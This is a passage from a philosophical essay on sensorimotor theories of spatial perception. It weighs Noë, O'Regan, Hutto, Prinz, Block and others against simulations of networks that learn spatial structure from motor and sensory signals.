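The philosopher Susan Hurley raised a different objection to explaining spatial perception by behaviour. If a sound seems to come from the left because the listener is ready to turn left, we still need to explain what makes that turn a turn *to the left*. Hurley called the assumption that movements come with their spatial meaning already attached "the myth of the giving". Evans's answer is that perception and behaviour acquire their spatial meaning together.

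Hurley's objection applies quite literally to the dot world's network and V-JEPA 2, whose designers supplied spatial content in the form of action labels.

A naive agent has no such labels, but Evans's theory creates a problem for it too. There are infinitely many ways to bring a hand to a given place, and infinitely many patterns of muscular force for each of them. Evans therefore suspected that the connections between perception and behaviour could be stated only in spatial terms, such as "walking forward two feet". If so, an agent with only raw motor signals might seem to have no way to begin perceiving space.

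The simulations provide a partial answer. Once an agent has grouped its postures by position, it can describe a movement by its starting and ending groups instead of by joint angles. The agent thus acquires something like Evans's spatial vocabulary without being given it. The simulations provide little evidence about the patterns of force, because they assume that the arm simply arrives at each posture.

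### A theory without inner pictures and models full of codes

O'Regan and Noë deny that seeing consists in building an internal representation of the world. O'Regan had earlier attacked the idea of a "faithful metric-preserving replica of the outside world inside the head", as Myin and Degenaar recall in *Enactive Vision*. Noë gives the example of someone who wants to know how many bookshelves are in the room. They can turn and look, so they don't need to carry a copy of the room in their head.

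Yet the networks that best support the theory's claims about space all build internal codes, and Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz judged their experiment successful because the codes preserved distances. Does the theory's best evidence contradict it?

In *Knowing what?* (2005), Daniel Hutto blames this problem on O'Regan and Noë's own description of vision as exploration "mediated by knowledge" of sensorimotor contingencies. For example, they say that the feeling of seeing a stationary object consists in knowing that the object would shift one way on the retina if the eyes moved left, and the other way if they moved right. Hutto points out that this is knowledge *that* something is so, which is what a traditional theory says the brain represents. Calling it know-how doesn't help, since nobody has learned the skill of moving images across their own retina. A stone falls according to the law of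 gravity without having mastered it, and Hutto sees no reason to treat the senses differently.

Hutto therefore proposes removing knowledge from the theory and keeping only the activity. The feeling of seeing a stationary object would then consist in *the fact* that its image would shift in these ways, whether or not anyone knows it. He admits that the remaining claim is hard to dispute, because it amounts to the view that seeing is an activity by which one explores the world.

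This version leaves nothing to learn. The sensorimotor law φ depends on the agent's body and surroundings, so training the 2019 network does not change it. If the facts about φ were enough for perceiving space, training would make no difference to whether the network perceives it. Something in the agent has to change, and the dispute is about how to describe that change.

Myin and Degenaar accept Hutto's objection to mediating knowledge but describe the change in the organism as *attunement*, meaning that its past interactions have made it sensitive to how stimulation varies with movement. Attunement requires changes inside the organism, but they compare these changes to a bird's wings, which equip the bird to move through air without representing air.

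Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, took the opposite view in *A predictive processing theory of sensorimotor contingencies* (2014). He argues that mastery consists of the brain's predictive models, which include predictions about how the senses would respond to movements the perceiver could make but hasn't. The more of these predictions the brain has about an object, the more strongly the object seems to be really there. He argues that the colours some people with synaesthesia experience when they read letters don't seem to be part of the world because the brain has few predictions about how those colours would change if the person moved. Di Paolo's objection to putting mastery inside the brain's models is aimed at accounts like this one.

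The world models of 2026 look much more like Seth's theory than Hutto's, since they can predict the results of actions an agent never takes. Their success shows that such models can be sufficient for an agent but not that they are necessary, and Buhrmann and colleagues' bump-sorting agent worked without them.

Whether the theory can accept an internal code also depends on what the code represents. The 2019 network's encoder turns postures into positions and contains no picture of the room. O'Regan and Noë could accept such an encoder, and Myin and Degenaar could call it attunement. The network's predictor is harder to accommodate, because it had to learn what the room looked like from different places. Noë goes further, allowing that the brain may contain all sorts of representations and may even need them to perceive. He denies only that perceiving *is* the process of building them.

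The radical position is harder to defend for networks that use a map when the world is out of view, as in Levenstein's replay and Raju and colleagues' route planning. In both, an internal state takes the place of something absent, which is the usual reason for calling a state a representation. Noë's theory also allows for this. He describes a traveller who wants to reach a castle on a hill. If the castle is visible, the traveller can keep it in sight and walk towards it, but at night or in a maze of dead ends this fails and a map would help. He regards such cases as thinking about the world in its absence rather than perceiving it. This keeps his theory consistent, but it means the theory explains how people see the room in front of them better than how they know what is behind the wall.

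### Which movements count

Different movements can produce the same change in what a person sees, and the change can also occur without any movement. Proponents of the theory therefore have to specify whether perceivers learn regularities that involve their own motor commands or regularities in sensation alone. Mossio and Taraborelli (2008), in *Action-Dependent Perceptual Invariants*, use this question to distinguish sensorimotor theories from James Gibson's ecological psychology, which also emphasises movement.

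Gibson's followers look for properties of the sensory flow that stay constant as the view changes. One is the cross ratio. For four points A, B, C and D in a line, it is

(AD · BC) / (AC · BD).

Four evenly spaced marks on a road, at 0, 1, 2 and 3, have a cross ratio of (3 · 1) / (2 · 2) = ¾. Someone looking along the road sees the marks crowd together towards the horizon, perhaps at image heights of 0, ½, ⅔ and ¾, but the cross ratio is still (¾ · ⅙) / (⅔ · ¼) = ¾. A cross ratio that stays the same as the view changes is therefore a sign that the marks keep their arrangement, whether the observer walks, someone carries the observer, or the road moves. Mossio and Taraborelli call such regularities transformation-specific. In their reading, sensorimotor theories require motor-specific regularities, which link a change in sensation to the particular motor command that caused it.

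The two views predict different results when people receive the same images while moving in different ways. If only the flow of sensation matters, people should see the same thing, at least when the movement adds no information the task requires. If motor commands matter, what they see may change.

Mark Wexler ran such a test in 2003 with a moving pattern that people could see either as fixed in the room or as fixed relative to themselves. They tended to see it as fixed in the room when they moved their own heads, but as fixed relative to themselves when they moved themselves in a wheelchair with their heads held still. They controlled their movement both times, so what they saw depended on which movement they made.

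Other evidence favours Gibson's view. Mossio and Taraborelli cite William Warren's report that people who had learned to judge depth with a sensory substitution device could still do so when they switched to the other arm or held the arm at new angles. Their learning was evidently not tied to the motor commands they had practised. Mossio and Taraborelli conclude that perception may use both kinds of regularity, but they warn that a theory allowing both must predict when each applies, because otherwise no result could count against it.

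The simulations suggest how the two kinds might fit together. An agent starts with motor-specific laws because it can record only which sensations go with which motor states. It arrives at space by finding that many motor states are equivalent and discarding what is specific to each. One would expect Warren's result after this has happened. But the simulated arms could not reproduce it, because a map of one arm's postures contains no information about the other arm's. An agent would also have to discover that both arms move through the same space, and Laflaquière and colleagues have only suggested how it might do so.

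### Does motor knowledge constitute perception or cause it?

Noë claims that sensorimotor knowledge is part of perceiving itself, which is stronger than the uncontroversial claim that movement affects what people perceive. He contrasts perceiving with photography, where the photographer has to carry the camera to the right spot but carrying it is not part of the photograph.

Noë's best argument about space concerns touch. There is no single sensation of a rectangle. Someone who holds a box feels its shape by understanding how the sensations would change if their hands slid along an edge or round a corner. Noë then imagines a person who is deaf and blind, has no sense of the body's position and cannot move, but whose skin still works. If someone pressed a warm spoon against this person's thigh, Noë thinks the person might feel only warmth, with no location. Nobody has tested this, and it is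 hard to see how anyone could, because the person could not answer.

Prinz (2006), in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, replies that Noë's evidence shows only that sensorimotor skill causally affects perception, not that it constitutes perception. Movement turns on a motion-sensitive lamp, but the lamp's brightness doesn't consist of movement. Watching a speaker's lips can change the syllable people hear, yet nobody concludes that vision is part of hearing. Noë maintains that inverting lenses change how things look until the wearer has learned new movements, but even if he is right, that could also be just a causal influence.

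Prinz also thinks that vision can represent space without help from movement, because the parts of a visual image, like those of a picture, can be laid out along spatial axes. Neighbouring cells in the visual cortex usually respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. An observer can see that two cells lie side by side, but this helps a naive agent only if something in the agent treats the cells as neighbours. However, Pierce and Kuipers' program worked out the layout of a robot's sensors by comparing their readings, without using its motor signals. An agent can therefore learn the layout of its own field of view without knowing its motor commands, although this doesn't give it the layout of the room.

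Prinz makes a similar point about the shapes of objects. Noë says that we see a tilted coin as round because we know how its appearance would change if we moved. Prinz answers that someone who sat still could learn the same thing by watching coins turn. The video models that Huang and colleagues examined had learned a great deal about three-dimensional scenes without acting, which supports Prinz's point.

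Paralysis seems to count against Noë too, because people who become paralysed don't go blind or lose their sense of where things are. His defenders have several replies:

- Noë says that paralysed people can usually move their eyes and head, and that they still understand how movement would change what they sense.
- Myin and Degenaar say that present experience can depend on past movements, as it presumably also does in dreams.
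- Grush says that an injury to the spinal cord leaves the cortex free to prepare movements that the body can't carry out.

All three are reasonable for adults who once moved normally. Infants with muscle atrophy are a better test, because they have had little chance to learn from moving. Prinz cites a 2002 study by Rivière and Lécuyer that found no deficit in such infants' visual understanding of space. Noë would have to say that the movements they could still make, perhaps of their eyes, had taught them enough. That may be true, but the theory would then require much less movement.

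In *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"* (O'Regan and Block, 2012), Ned Block asks which sensorimotor laws determine experience. He describes an experiment in which people reached for blocks placed between 5 and 70 degrees from their line of sight. They adjusted their grip about as accurately at 70 degrees as at 5, although conscious vision is roughly a tenth as good that far out. So the law that links sight to grip doesn't match what people experience. O'Regan answers that being able to grip things at the edge of vision is part of what seeing them there is like, and that every law the brain is tuned to helps determine experience. This deals with the counterexample, but it comes close to implying that any difference in the laws changes experience, which Clark and Toribio (2002) had questioned in *Sensorimotor chauvinism?*.

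Block thinks that no one can pick out the relevant laws without already appealing to conscious experience. For space, Poincaré's test answers him better than O'Regan does. It picks out the laws of space by which changes movement can cancel, without referring to experience. Although the test can also admit changes in brightness, it makes clear which laws the claim about space concerns, and this is still unclear for the claim about the feel of red.

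### What a simulation could settle

Simulations can test whether an agent could learn the structure of space from its own motor and sensory signals, and under what conditions. They have shown that an agent can predict well without forming a map. Gornet and Thomson's network encoded positions from images alone, which counts against the view that an agent needs access to its own movements to do so. Simulations in simple worlds support the claim that regularities between movement and sensation are enough to learn the structure of space in suitable surroundings, but the claim could still fail in realistic worlds.

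Evans's and Grush's view can also be tested, though the experiments on motor prediction haven't done so. Researchers could take two networks that predict equally well, but only one of which has codes laid out like space, and train both to reach for lamps in one half of a room. If only the network with spatial codes could then reach lamps in the other half without searching, those codes would have the direct connection to behaviour that Evans describes. If both networks did equally well, the spatial codes would look more like a map that only the researchers use.

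Cutting off a trained network's motor signals would not bear on whether sensorimotor knowledge constitutes experience. If the network's codes for position survived, Prinz could say that movement had only been a cause during training, and Noë could say that the network still had the knowledge it had gained by moving. If the codes did not survive, Noë could say that they had consisted in sensorimotor knowledge, and Prinz could say that they had lost a cause they depended on. Neither result would show that the network experienced anything.
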